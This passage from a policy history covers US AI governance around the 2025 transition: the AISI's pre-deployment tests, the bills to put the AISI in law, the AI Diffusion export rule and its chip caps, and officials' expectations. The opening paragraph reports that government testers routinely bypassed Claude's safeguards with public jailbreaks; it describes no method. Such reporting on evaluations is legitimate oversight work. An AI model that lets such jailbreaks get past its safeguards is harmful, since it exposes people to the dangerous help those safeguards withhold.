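The most worrying result was that Claude's safeguards against harmful requests often failed. In most cases, the American testers got past them with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written for that purpose. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the British testers also got past them routinely. Both institutes said other AI systems had the same weakness. They did not publish a comparable test of o1's safeguards.

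In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was, or was not, safe to release. They had tested it for a limited time and spent far less than it would cost to hire a person for the same tasks. Users with more time would probably find ways to make it perform better. The institutes also could not have stopped a release if they had found something alarming.

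The tests showed that the AISI could do the kind of work the memorandum had assigned it. Experts from the NSA and CISA helped with its cybersecurity tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The memorandum required the institute to seek to test two unreleased models by April 2025, and o1 came out within six weeks of Biden's signature.

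### The attempt to give the institute a basis in law

Two bills would have given the AISI a basis in statute, which it lacked. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, from the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young, by voice vote on 31 July 2024, according to the committee's *Executive Session* (2024). The House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, by voice vote on 11 September.

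The two bills differed a good deal, as the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) sets out:

| | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Staff it could appoint | 30, until 2035 | 15, until 2029 |
| Money authorised | No amount given | $10 million for 2025 |
| Expiry | Testing programme ends after seven years | Whole section ends after six years |
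| Other provisions | Testing programme with national laboratories; alliances with like-minded governments | Support for federal agencies in reducing AI risks |

Both relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. If Congress had passed the House bill, the institute would have gained legal protection against abolition by a new Commerce Secretary. But the bill ruled out any power of enforcement over AI developers or anyone else, and it barred federal and state governments from using what a company told the institute to regulate that company.

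In the House committee, members of both parties supported the bill but argued about money and the name. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said it "significantly underfunds" the work. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, replied that $10 million was twice what NIST had spent on all its AI work in the 2024 fiscal year. Lofgren also feared that a new name would cause confusion at home and abroad, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*. (The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name anyway in June 2025.)

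The most important opponent was Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, who saw the Senate bill as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation. Communications Daily (2024) reported that in July the committee voted 14 to 12, along party lines, against a Cruz amendment that would have rescinded Biden's AI order. The committee accepted other amendments from him, including one against federal rules or guidance for developers to design AI "in an equitable way", according to the newsletter Transformer.

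Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reports that Cruz proposed an amendment to replace the entire bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order and anything similar, and that no other senator supported it. Unless there were two amendments, this conflicts with the party-line vote, which suggests that other senators did support him.

After the election, the bill's supporters still hoped it would pass in the final weeks of the session. Obernolte was "highly confident" that at least part of it would, perhaps in the annual defence bill, and the Republican senator Mike Rounds had just become a sponsor. Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, was more doubtful because neither bill provided any money. Congress authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," Foster said in NOTUS's *Republicans and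 Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*.

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson had been working on a package of AI measures to attach to a must-pass bill. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that the package was not in the text of the defence bill that the leaders published on 7 December. Schumer said that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation before the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election.

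Schumer had an interest in blaming the other party, but Axios also attributed the failure to a few Republican senators, including Cruz. They had little reason to accept a compromise in December, because Cruz was about to chair the Commerce Committee and Republicans would control both chambers and the White House from January. The unresolved differences between the two bills probably also made passage harder, although the House committee's Democratic staff had told FedScoop that the two chambers could settle them.

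Congress passed the defence bill on 18 December. According to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024), the bill's AI provisions were the first and probably the only ones this Congress enacted, and they mostly promoted military use of AI. One of them provided for an AI Security Center within the NSA, the same body that Biden's memorandum had asked to run classified cyber tests with the AISI. Congress was therefore willing to write AI security work into law when an intelligence agency did it.

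Young said he would reintroduce the Senate bill in 2025 and was "happy to call it something else" if that would win over its opponents.

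## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before the inauguration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then exempted, capped or blocked shipments according to the buyer's location and ownership. It also introduced a control on exporting the weights of the most powerful models. Unlike Biden's memorandum, which gave orders only to federal agencies, the rule bound companies, many of them foreign.

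### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

US controls on AI chips began in October 2022 and at first applied mainly to China. A year later BIS extended them to more countries, and to any company with a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company operated. An ordinary buyer in Poland or Brazil still needed no licence.

Chinese companies could exploit that gap. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites credible public reports of Chinese firms buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no control applied.

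BIS also worried about legal sales. Leading developers planned to build chip clusters by 2030 that were many times larger than any in existence, some of them outside the United States. BIS thought that every export of a leading model, or of the means to train one, added to the risk of theft, even when the buyer was in an allied country with good export controls. But it accepted that foreign companies needed many chips to benefit from AI, and that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead. It therefore tried to let chips spread while keeping the largest clusters and the best models in places it considered safe.

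BIS said it had spent the past year studying the question with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies. If so, the work began well before the election, as did the work on the memorandum.

### How BIS measures a chip

Every limit in the rule is in units of total processing performance, or TPP, a measure that BIS adopted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

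TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second at its theoretical peak. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count that as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. In practice, TPP is the speed on the chip's data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number. If a chip can work with numbers of different lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

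Take Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models when BIS was writing the rule. It peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, and the result is almost the same. (Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which depend on skipping zeros in the data. BIS ignores those.)

The worldwide licence requirement applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their TPP per unit of chip area was high enough. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold.

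An order counted toward a limit according to the total TPP of its chips. The limit for most countries was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 49,924). CSIS used a slightly higher TPP for the H100 and got 49,901, according to TrendForce, a market research firm.

The same limit allows fewer chips of a newer type. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a limit of 790 million TPP allows only about 22,000 of them. CSIS warned that the caps might in effect shrink for this reason. A country could still import the same amount of computing power, but that amount would fall further behind the leading clusters, which were growing several-fold each year.

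### Three groups of countries

BIS divided the world into three groups, which commentators usually call tiers. Tier 1 is close allies, Tier 3 is countries under a US arms embargo, and Tier 2 is everyone else.

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others | No licence needed, but the buyer must certify how it will use them | No licence needed |
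| Middle group | All other countries | Small orders free; larger ones under a national cap or through an approved operator | Normally refused, except to companies from allied countries with secure facilities |
| Arms-embargoed | 22 countries and Macau | Normally refused, as before | Normally refused |

Ten of the 18 allies were members of the European Union: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments worked to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served common security interests, but it did not publish an assessment of each country. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists the arms-embargoed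 group in full. The group included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Cambodia, Haiti and Iraq.

The middle group was very mixed. It included India, Israel, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen, as well as 17 of the European Union's 27 members. It also included Kenya and Singapore, which had joined the Network in San Francisco only two months earlier.

A company's group depended on where its ultimate parent was based as well as on its own location. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of the Swedish carmaker Volvo. Sweden was a close ally, but the Chinese company Geely owns most of Volvo, so Volvo would count as Chinese.

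Buyers in allied countries had to promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a model covered by the weights control. Buyers had to promise this once, and the seller had to send the promise to BIS only if the buyer was receiving about 16,000 H100s or more.

Most advanced chips are made in Asia, so a rule covering only goods leaving the United States would have missed them. BIS therefore used its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to foreign goods made with American technology or equipment, and expanded its reach for AI chips to the whole world. A chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Brazil now needed the same permission as one shipped from California.

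### Small orders and national caps

A company in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. It had to buy directly from the exporter and certify that it was still under the limit. Exporters had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment above roughly 200 H100s. These licence-free orders did not count toward the country's cap, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

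The limit applied to the ultimate parent, so a company could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. But BIS did not limit how many separate companies in one country could use the exception. Thirty unrelated buyers could together import 51,000 H100s a year, more than the country's entire three-year cap. A smuggler with enough shell companies might have been able to import as many.

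For larger orders, an exporter had to apply for a licence and attach a purchase order for the actual quantity. BIS would normally approve applications until licences for a country totalled 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse them after that. It promised to publish running totals so that buyers could see how much was left.

All countries in the middle group had the same cap, so India could import no more this way than Malta. A government could get up to double the cap, about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these deals as aligning a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

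### The two kinds of approved data-centre operator

The largest clusters had to go through a separate system, based on a status for trusted data centres that BIS had created in October 2024. The rule divided that status into two types.

Companies from allied countries could apply to become universal validated end users. One approval let them build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group, but they could put at most 25% of their computing power outside the allied countries, and at most 7% in any one country of the middle group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. If it owned the equivalent of a million H100s, it could put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 of those in India.

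Companies from the middle group could become national validated end users. They needed a separate approval for each country where they wanted to operate, and each approval came with a ceiling that rose every few months:

| Period | Ceiling per company and country (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| April–June 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
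| October–December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

All the figures are exact multiples of 15,825, so BIS was evidently counting in H100s. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, explains that the figures are cumulative, so each ceiling includes everything the company already has. BIS aimed to keep these companies about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. The companies' chips did not count toward the national cap.

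BIS was less clear about what a government had to do before its companies could qualify. It wrote in the section on applications that the United States "may" seek assurances from the government first, but in the security guidelines it made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. On the stricter reading, no company from the middle group could get this status until its government had negotiated with the United States.

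### The security conditions

Both kinds of operator had to meet three pages of conditions. Their data centres had to follow the US government's standard for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The operator needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a response time of 15 minutes.

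Some of the conditions were specific to AI. Operators had to keep the weights of controlled models on machines that no other organisation used. They also had to work out how fast data needed to flow through each connection to the weights, and block anything faster. If someone could still copy the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow set of approved requests. These measures would slow down a thief who had already got into the system, since a large model's weights contain so much data.

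An operator also could not depend on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from companies in the arms-embargoed group, which includes China, or on equipment that US telecoms regulators had listed as a security threat, such as Huawei's. It could not have ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies. It had to report the number and location of its chips twice a year and let BIS inspect its records and facilities. Applicants from the middle group also had to explain how they could prove that chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby servers.

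Several of these conditions also applied to the operator's parent and subsidiaries, so BIS was offering foreign companies access to chips in return for following parts of US policy on China throughout their business.

### One company and three orders

Suppose a cloud company in Warsaw, with no foreign parent, wants to buy H100s for a data centre in Poland once the rule applies.

If the company orders 1,000 chips, the total is 15.8 million TPP, which fits within the exception for small orders. The company signs the certificate, and the exporter notifies BIS because the shipment is above 200 chips. The exporter can then ship the chips without BIS approval.

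An order for 20,000 H100s would use about 316 million TPP, or 40% of Poland's cap. The exporter would have to apply for a licence, which BIS would probably grant if enough of the cap remained. The rest of the country could then buy about 30,000 H100s until the end of 2027, unless the Polish government negotiated an increase. The buyer could avoid competing for the cap by becoming a national validated end user, but it would have to meet the security conditions.

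To buy 100,000 chips, the company has to become a national validated end user, because the order would exceed Poland's cap by about 150 chips even if the cap were doubled. That status may require a deal between the Polish and US governments. The company still cannot have all the chips until October 2025, when the ceiling for national validated end users reaches 100,000. It also needs permission from BIS to use them to train a model covered by the weights control.

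The company could instead rent computing power from an American cloud provider with a data centre in Poland. The provider would face its own 7% limit there. It could rent out chips for running models, but not for training a controlled model.

The control on model weights began at 10^26 training operations. If H100s run at 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, the 1,700 allowed under the small-order exception would, by a rough calculation, take nearly five years to perform that many operations. The 50,000 allowed under a country's cap would take about two months. The exception was therefore far too small for training a leading model, but a country that put its whole cap into one cluster could have trained a model at the threshold, so BIS was relying on leading models to require more computing power over time.

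### The control on model weights

BIS required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Biden had used the same threshold for reporting in Executive Order 14110. BIS wrote the number into its own regulation, so it remained there when Trump revoked the order.

BIS gave two reasons for treating weights more strictly than chips: anyone who obtains a model's weights can remove its safeguards much more easily, and a thief can copy the weights around the world in moments, after which nobody can get them back. BIS would therefore normally refuse a licence for companies from outside the allied countries. Companies from allied countries could store weights in the middle group of countries without a licence if the facility met the main security standards. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law.

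The control applied only to the weights, so customers anywhere could still use the models over the internet. BIS also exempted all models with published weights. It judged that their benefits, including for safety research, outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none above the threshold. A developer could add a limited amount of training to a published model and keep the result private without a licence.

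The threshold could also rise without a new regulation. A closed model was exempt if it took less computation to train than a developer would need to match the best published model. The AISI and the Energy Department were to help determine that amount. As published models improved, the control would cover fewer closed ones, which made sense because nobody would need to steal a closed model if a better one were freely available. But a developer in any country, including China, could therefore weaken the control by publishing a strong enough model.

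BIS admitted that training computation was only a proxy for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures.

### The dates

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, which was also the deadline for comments. Operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main standards for data-centre security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed these deadlines on its website as 120 and 365 days after the rule's publication on 15 January 2025.

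BIS said the delay would give companies time to study the rule and comment on it before they had to comply. The delay also gave Trump's officials almost four months to decide what to do before then. In May they announced that BIS would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records.

These dates suggest that Biden's officials did not design the rule to constrain the next administration. A rule is hardest to undo once companies have spent money complying and governments have signed agreements under it, and the delay meant that little of this would happen by 20 January. The national caps ran only to 2027, with later ones subject to annual review. Trump's officials would also have had to negotiate all the arrangements with foreign governments. But the caps covered three of the new president's four years,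 and Biden's officials could have left the whole subject to their successors.

### The dispute over the rule's merits

Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, attacked the rule in a blog post on the day it came out, complaining that officials had drafted it in secret and that it covered technology already common in gaming computers. The complaint about secrecy was the stronger of the two, because BIS had used its exemption from the normal rulemaking procedure and never published a proposal. The complaint about gaming computers was weak, because BIS had widened an existing exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centres could go without a licence to any country outside the arms-embargoed group.

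A week earlier, after details of the plan became known, Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, had argued that the government was about to regulate ordinary commercial cloud computing and would push foreign customers toward Chinese suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association and ITI, the trade association that had campaigned for the AISI, also warned that American companies would lose markets to foreign competitors. Both groups objected to making such a large change so close to a presidential transition.

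Oracle had a particular reason to worry, because the limits for universal validated end users were percentages of a company's total computing power and so favoured companies that already had a great deal of it. A provider with a million H100s could put 70,000 in one middle-group country, while a provider with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there. SemiAnalysis subtitled its article "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears". But in February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly urged the Trump administration to change the rule's treatment of the middle group, which he said would help China's AI industry.

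Foreign governments mostly objected to their place on the list. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a statement on 13 January that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule fit poorly with the EU's single market, because a company could buy chips freely for a data centre in Germany but faced a cap in Poland. Poland, a NATO member, also protested, and BIS's published criteria do not explain why it was placed in the same group as Yemen.

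The White House replied that most orders were too small to need a licence, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. It presented the national cap as a guarantee that foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses could still get American technology. This addressed the fear that ordinary users would go without chips, but it did little for countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which wanted to become centres of AI computing.

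The more important disagreement was whether the caps would send customers to China. Defenders of the rule argued that Chinese companies could not yet make enough advanced chips to replace Nvidia abroad, partly because earlier US controls had cut them off from the best manufacturing equipment. If so, middle-group countries would have to accept American terms, at least for a few years. Opponents argued that over a longer period, a government that resented the caps might help a Chinese competitor grow. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Heim (2025) asks whether export controls can create a US-led global AI ecosystem. The answer depended on how quickly China's chip industry would catch up, which neither side knew.

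There were few firm estimates of the rule's effects. BIS expected companies to file 800 more submissions, such as licence applications, because of the rule, but gave no figure for lost sales in the published text. SemiAnalysis doubted that Western demand would make up for what Nvidia lost elsewhere, because the price of H100s was already falling. Nobody could check these forecasts because BIS never enforced the caps.

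The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) docket shows 67 comments on the rule when the comment period closed. Unlike some other AI companies, Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and wanted parts of it to be stricter. It asked for more money for enforcement and a lower limit on orders without a licence, because smugglers could exploit the existing limit. But it proposed letting middle-group countries with secure data centres buy more chips.

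## What the outgoing officials expected to last

Biden's officials spoke openly about how their AI policies would fare under Trump, and mostly predicted that he would keep them. They thought his administration would share their goals, above all staying ahead of China. Relying on a successor's agreement is different from entrenchment, which is meant to bind even a successor who dislikes the policy. Officials' statements alone are rarely enough to tell which they intended, because someone who wanted to bind Trump would also have had reason to present the policy as one he would like. Their actions when they had a choice are a useful check on those statements.

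### Plans made before the election

Two senior officials briefed reporters the evening before Biden's memorandum came out. According to the transcript, the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), neither mentioned the election or a possible successor, but they said the companion framework would need continuous updating. Sullivan repeated this the next day and told his audience of officers that they would have to keep revising the country's approach to AI for years. These remarks suggest that the officials were not trying to fix the policy in place.

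The outgoing officials wanted the memorandum to matter for a long time. Officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had inspired it, including NSC-68, a 1950 document that recommended a massive arms build-up in response to the Soviet nuclear programme.

In the same speech, Sullivan previewed "a new global approach to AI diffusion", which became the chip rule. He said it came out of a year of discussions in the White House Situation Room and with allies and companies. The Network's meeting was also already scheduled by then. Claims Journal (2024) reported in mid-September that the meeting was meant to start technical cooperation before the Paris summit in February.

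All three projects were therefore under way before the election. That explains why the chip rule existed, but not why officials published it in January. They released it nearly twelve weeks after Sullivan previewed it, and by then they knew that Trump's team would have to administer it.

### Buchanan's forecast in December

In a public interview on 9 December 2024, Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of what the White House expected. Gregory Allen of CSIS had planned to treat it as an exit interview, but Buchanan pointed out that the administration had 42 days left. He said he would use all of them to work on getting power to data centres, a task set by the memorandum. He also hinted at the chip rule. Sullivan had suggested in October that there would be "more to say" on who could buy American chips. Buchanan confirmed this and added that the government would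 probably have views on the number of chips as well as on who used them.

Allen asked which parts of Biden's AI policy had to survive. Buchanan predicted "far more continuity than not continuity." He expected Trump's team to agree on building AI infrastructure at home, attracting skilled people, getting AI into the national security agencies, denying China the technology, and making AI systems safe. He expected disagreement over how the policy applied to domestic agencies, and said the new team would make its own decisions there.

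He argued that the AISI imposed nothing on anyone, since companies worked with it entirely by choice, and he did not see why that should divide the parties. He called the Network's work "non-partisan" and said Trump had a commercial reason to keep it, because American companies did not want to face 193 different national standards. According to the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he added, "I certainly hope it continues."

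Buchanan was making a forecast, but he was also trying to persuade the incoming team, who might be listening. When Allen asked what the Trump administration would have to do for the memorandum to succeed, Buchanan explained why the government needed to catch up with private companies on AI but did not list any steps. His parting advice was to get the technical details right, and he said that many of the vital decisions on AI and chips were still to come.

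Other people also thought the AISI had a fair chance. In *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024), Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis saw no reason to expect "a 180" in its work. At the San Francisco meeting covered in that article, Raimondo told the delegates that "this room is bigger than politics" and that dangerous AI was in neither party's interest. A month later the Republican senator Mike Rounds said the AISI's parent agency, NIST, might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services across government. But *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (Basu, 2024) also identified doubters close to Trump, including Cruz and Vice President-elect J.D. Vance, who had warned that too much regulation would help only established technology companies. Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University, expected the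 new administration to include both people who wanted almost no regulation and people who wanted the government to watch AI closely. Buchanan's prediction was reasonable for December 2024, though the group it concerned was divided.

### The case for not waiting

Raimondo and Sullivan presented the chip rule to reporters on 12 January 2025, the day before its release. Raimondo hoped Trump's officials would use the 120-day comment period to hear from experts, companies and partner countries. She fully expected that they "may make changes as a result of that input," according to Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products*. Sullivan said the limits would have to change with the technology and described the rule as infrastructure that his team would "pass off to the next team".

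In Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*, Sullivan explained that the rule could not be left entirely to the incoming administration because the United States was only six to 18 months ahead of China in AI and was in a "critical time window". (Export Compliance Daily attributes the estimate to an unnamed official on the call.) If the lead was that short, a new administration could use up much of it by taking half a year to write its own rule.

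The other argument was that buyers, including Chinese ones, would stockpile chips if the government delayed, because companies already knew that a rule was coming. The official who gave this warning recalled that before strict US controls reached Huawei, the company had stored enough chips to supply its telecoms base stations for years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*.

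Both arguments do not fit well with the rule's timetable. One official defended the rule by saying that "every minute counts", but most of it did not apply until 15 May. This unusually long delay meant that a buyer in Brazil could go on ordering chips without a licence for four months. The delay makes more sense as a concession to the companies and to Trump's team, and it weakened the rule as an emergency measure.

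### Contact with Trump's team

The two national security teams clearly talked, but there is very little evidence that they discussed these measures. Sullivan met Mike Waltz, Trump's choice to succeed him, in November and looked forward to a "smooth handoff", according to MNI (2024). Waltz said the two teams were "hand in glove", but he was warning foreign adversaries not to exploit the transition, according to ABC News' *The Trump and Biden teams insist they're working hand in glove*. By mid-January, Sullivan had briefed him privately and at length on policy around the world. At a joint appearance that week, Sullivan named AI among the main issues facing the new administration. Waltz raised the Mexican border, according to The New Arab's *Biden, Trump security advisers meet, pass ceremonial baton*. AI may well have come up in the private briefings, but neither man has said publicly whether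 it did.

The record is thinner on AI itself. Trump's transition team did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the AISI in November. Buchanan said in December that his side had done everything it could for an orderly transition on AI and chips. When asked whether he would meet Trump's team if it wanted to, he said he would be happy to, which suggests it had not yet invited him. On the January press call, officials declined to say whether they had discussed the chip rule with the incoming administration. One of them called the controls "bipartisan" and cited Republicans in Congress who had asked for tighter limits on chip exports, including the chairman of the House committee on China. The official would have had good reason to mention it if Trump's own advisers had approved the rule.

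The closest thing to an exchange of views on AI was a conversation between Sullivan and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist closely involved in Trump's transition. Andreessen had publicly called his discussions with Biden's officials "absolutely horrifying". Sullivan remembered a calmer talk, in which Andreessen urged him to think about getting the world to run on American AI as well as about the risks. Sullivan told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that this was "a very fair point". Opponents of the chip rule were making a similar argument that week.

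In his last days, Sullivan warned the public about AI. On 13 January a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat facing the next administration, and he chose AI over Russia and China, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Three days before leaving office, he called Axios to say that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe. He wanted Trump to seek an agreement on AI with Xi Jinping, as Biden had.

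### What Sullivan and Buchanan said later

Sullivan's later interviews support the view that he was relying on agreement. In January 2026 he described a planning exercise he organised in 2022 on how an AI race with China might unfold. Every scenario assumed that US export controls would stay in place, and nobody considered that the US government might loosen them itself. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he said in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*.

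Sullivan told The Wire China in March 2026 that he had expected Trump to keep the chip controls and refine them as the technology developed. It was "somewhat of a surprise" to him when Trump instead let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. He had based his expectation on Trump's first term, when the administration worked to keep the Dutch company ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. He had not thought Trump predictable in general, and had believed that both a grand bargain with Xi and an almost unlimited trade war were possible.

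Sullivan's surprise is consistent with what he said at the time. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that he was not worried about Trump making deals with technology companies to weaken the controls, The Verge reports. His surprise conveniently makes Trump's decision look more extreme, but it also means admitting an unflattering failure of imagination. The larger problem is that he was talking about controls on sales to China, which had existed since 2022. He could have been sure that those would last and still have expected Trump to rewrite the week-old rule for the rest of the world.

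In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalled in late 2025 that the memorandum had given the intelligence agencies "top cover and direction", meaning political backing for officials who wanted to change how their agencies worked. Such backing depends on someone in the White House continuing to provide it. "And then we were all out by January," Buchanan said, and he did not know what had happened since.

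### The charge of last-minute rule-making

Nearly all the criticism of timing concerned the chip rule. Oracle's Ken Glueck objected to such a large final rule "only days before the change in administration". The National Foreign Trade Council, which represents exporters, saw a pattern of bypassing normal procedure in the administration's "waning days". The Washington Times (2025), a conservative newspaper, went furthest, writing that Biden's team wanted to force the next administration to work from Biden's blueprint. It gave no source for this claim about their motives and acknowledged that Trump could undercut the rule.

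The companies would have disliked the rule whenever it was issued, but the timing helped them in some ways. Axios found that they saw the new administration as their chance to change it. "Thank heavens for the 120 days," said Tim Teter of Nvidia, whose company would not have had this opening if the rule had really tied Trump's hands.

Still, there is a serious general objection to issuing major rules in a government's last days. The people who write them will not have to enforce them or answer for the results, and voters have just chosen someone else. The new team has to spend its first months on its predecessor's decision. The Washington Times was right that the May deadline forced Trump's officials to choose quickly.

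The usual defence of making policy this late is that a president is responsible for national security until noon on 20 January. Rivals do not pause for the eleven weeks between an election and an inauguration, or for the months a new administration needs to fill its posts. Some observers wanted Biden's team to use the time. Ten days after the election, LaRivee (2024) wrote in *AI safety concerns transcend borders* that Trump's approach to AI would depend partly on what the outgoing administration did before it left. In the last weeks of his own first term, Trump had signed an order promoting "trustworthy" AI in the federal government, and O'Brien and Ortutay note that the policy carried over into Biden's presidency. But that order is a poor precedent for a rule that limited what companies could sell to most of the world, because it covered only federal agencies' own use of AI.

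As a middle course, BIS could have issued the rule as a proposal, which the trade association ITI asked Raimondo to do a week before it came out. Trump's officials would then have inherited the analysis and could have finished the rule, changed it or dropped it. The rule would not have had legal force from the first day, but BIS was giving most of that up anyway by delaying compliance until May. The main effect of choosing an interim final rule was that it would start to bind companies unless the new administration stopped it, whereas a proposal would have done nothing until the new administration acted on it.

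### How strong the evidence is for each measure

There is good evidence that Biden's officials meant NSM-25 to start a programme lasting several years, but little evidence that they meant it to bind Trump. NSM-25 called for five years of annual reports and took Cold War strategy as a model. However, they finished it before the election, in a form that any president could revoke, and it let officials below cabinet rank amend the safeguards.

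The Network is the clearest case of the officials hoping that the next administration would agree with them. Its strongest protection was that it had nine other members, but the officials had recruited them for a technical project and asked none of them for a binding commitment. Raimondo and Buchanan both argued that either party should want the work. A statute would have made the AISI harder to abolish, but only Congress could pass one, and the bills had Republican sponsors.

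The Diffusion Rule is harder to judge. BIS would have used a regulation in any case, but it deliberately issued an interim final rule instead of a proposal and set caps through 2027. Biden's officials clearly wanted Trump's team to start from their rule and to need a reason for abandoning it, but that is much weaker than trying to lock it in. Raimondo's invitation to change the rule is weak evidence that they meant to leave it open, because her successor could change it anyway. The compliance dates are better evidence, since they left the decision whether to go ahead to the incoming administration, which BIS had apparently not consulted.

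## The smaller measures of the last months and what became of them

Besides the memorandum, the Network and the chip rule, Trump's officials inherited seven smaller AI measures that the Biden administration had issued or proposed since September 2024. They dealt with some of these within days but took years to deal with others.

### The first week

On the evening of 20 January 2025, Trump signed an order revoking 78 Biden orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. He did not immediately say what would replace the AI order. AI developers no longer had to report to the government, and agencies no longer had to complete their unfinished tasks under the order, but the revocation did not undo finished work. By the end of 2024, agencies had reported more than 1,700 uses of AI, up from 757 a year earlier, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Alexandra Reeve Givens,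 who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the site that the agencies' guidance was largely in line with what Trump had wanted in his first term.

Trump left three other presidential documents on AI in force that day: NSM-25, the order on AI data centres and the order on cybersecurity. He told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days, but did not replace NSM-25 until June 2026.

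Trump also froze new regulations. Agencies could not propose or issue a rule until one of his appointees had reviewed it, and they had to consider a 60-day delay for rules published but not yet in effect. New presidents of both parties have issued such freezes. This one largely did not affect Biden's late chip rules, because BIS had put them into effect on publication or earlier, though companies did not have to comply with some of them until later.

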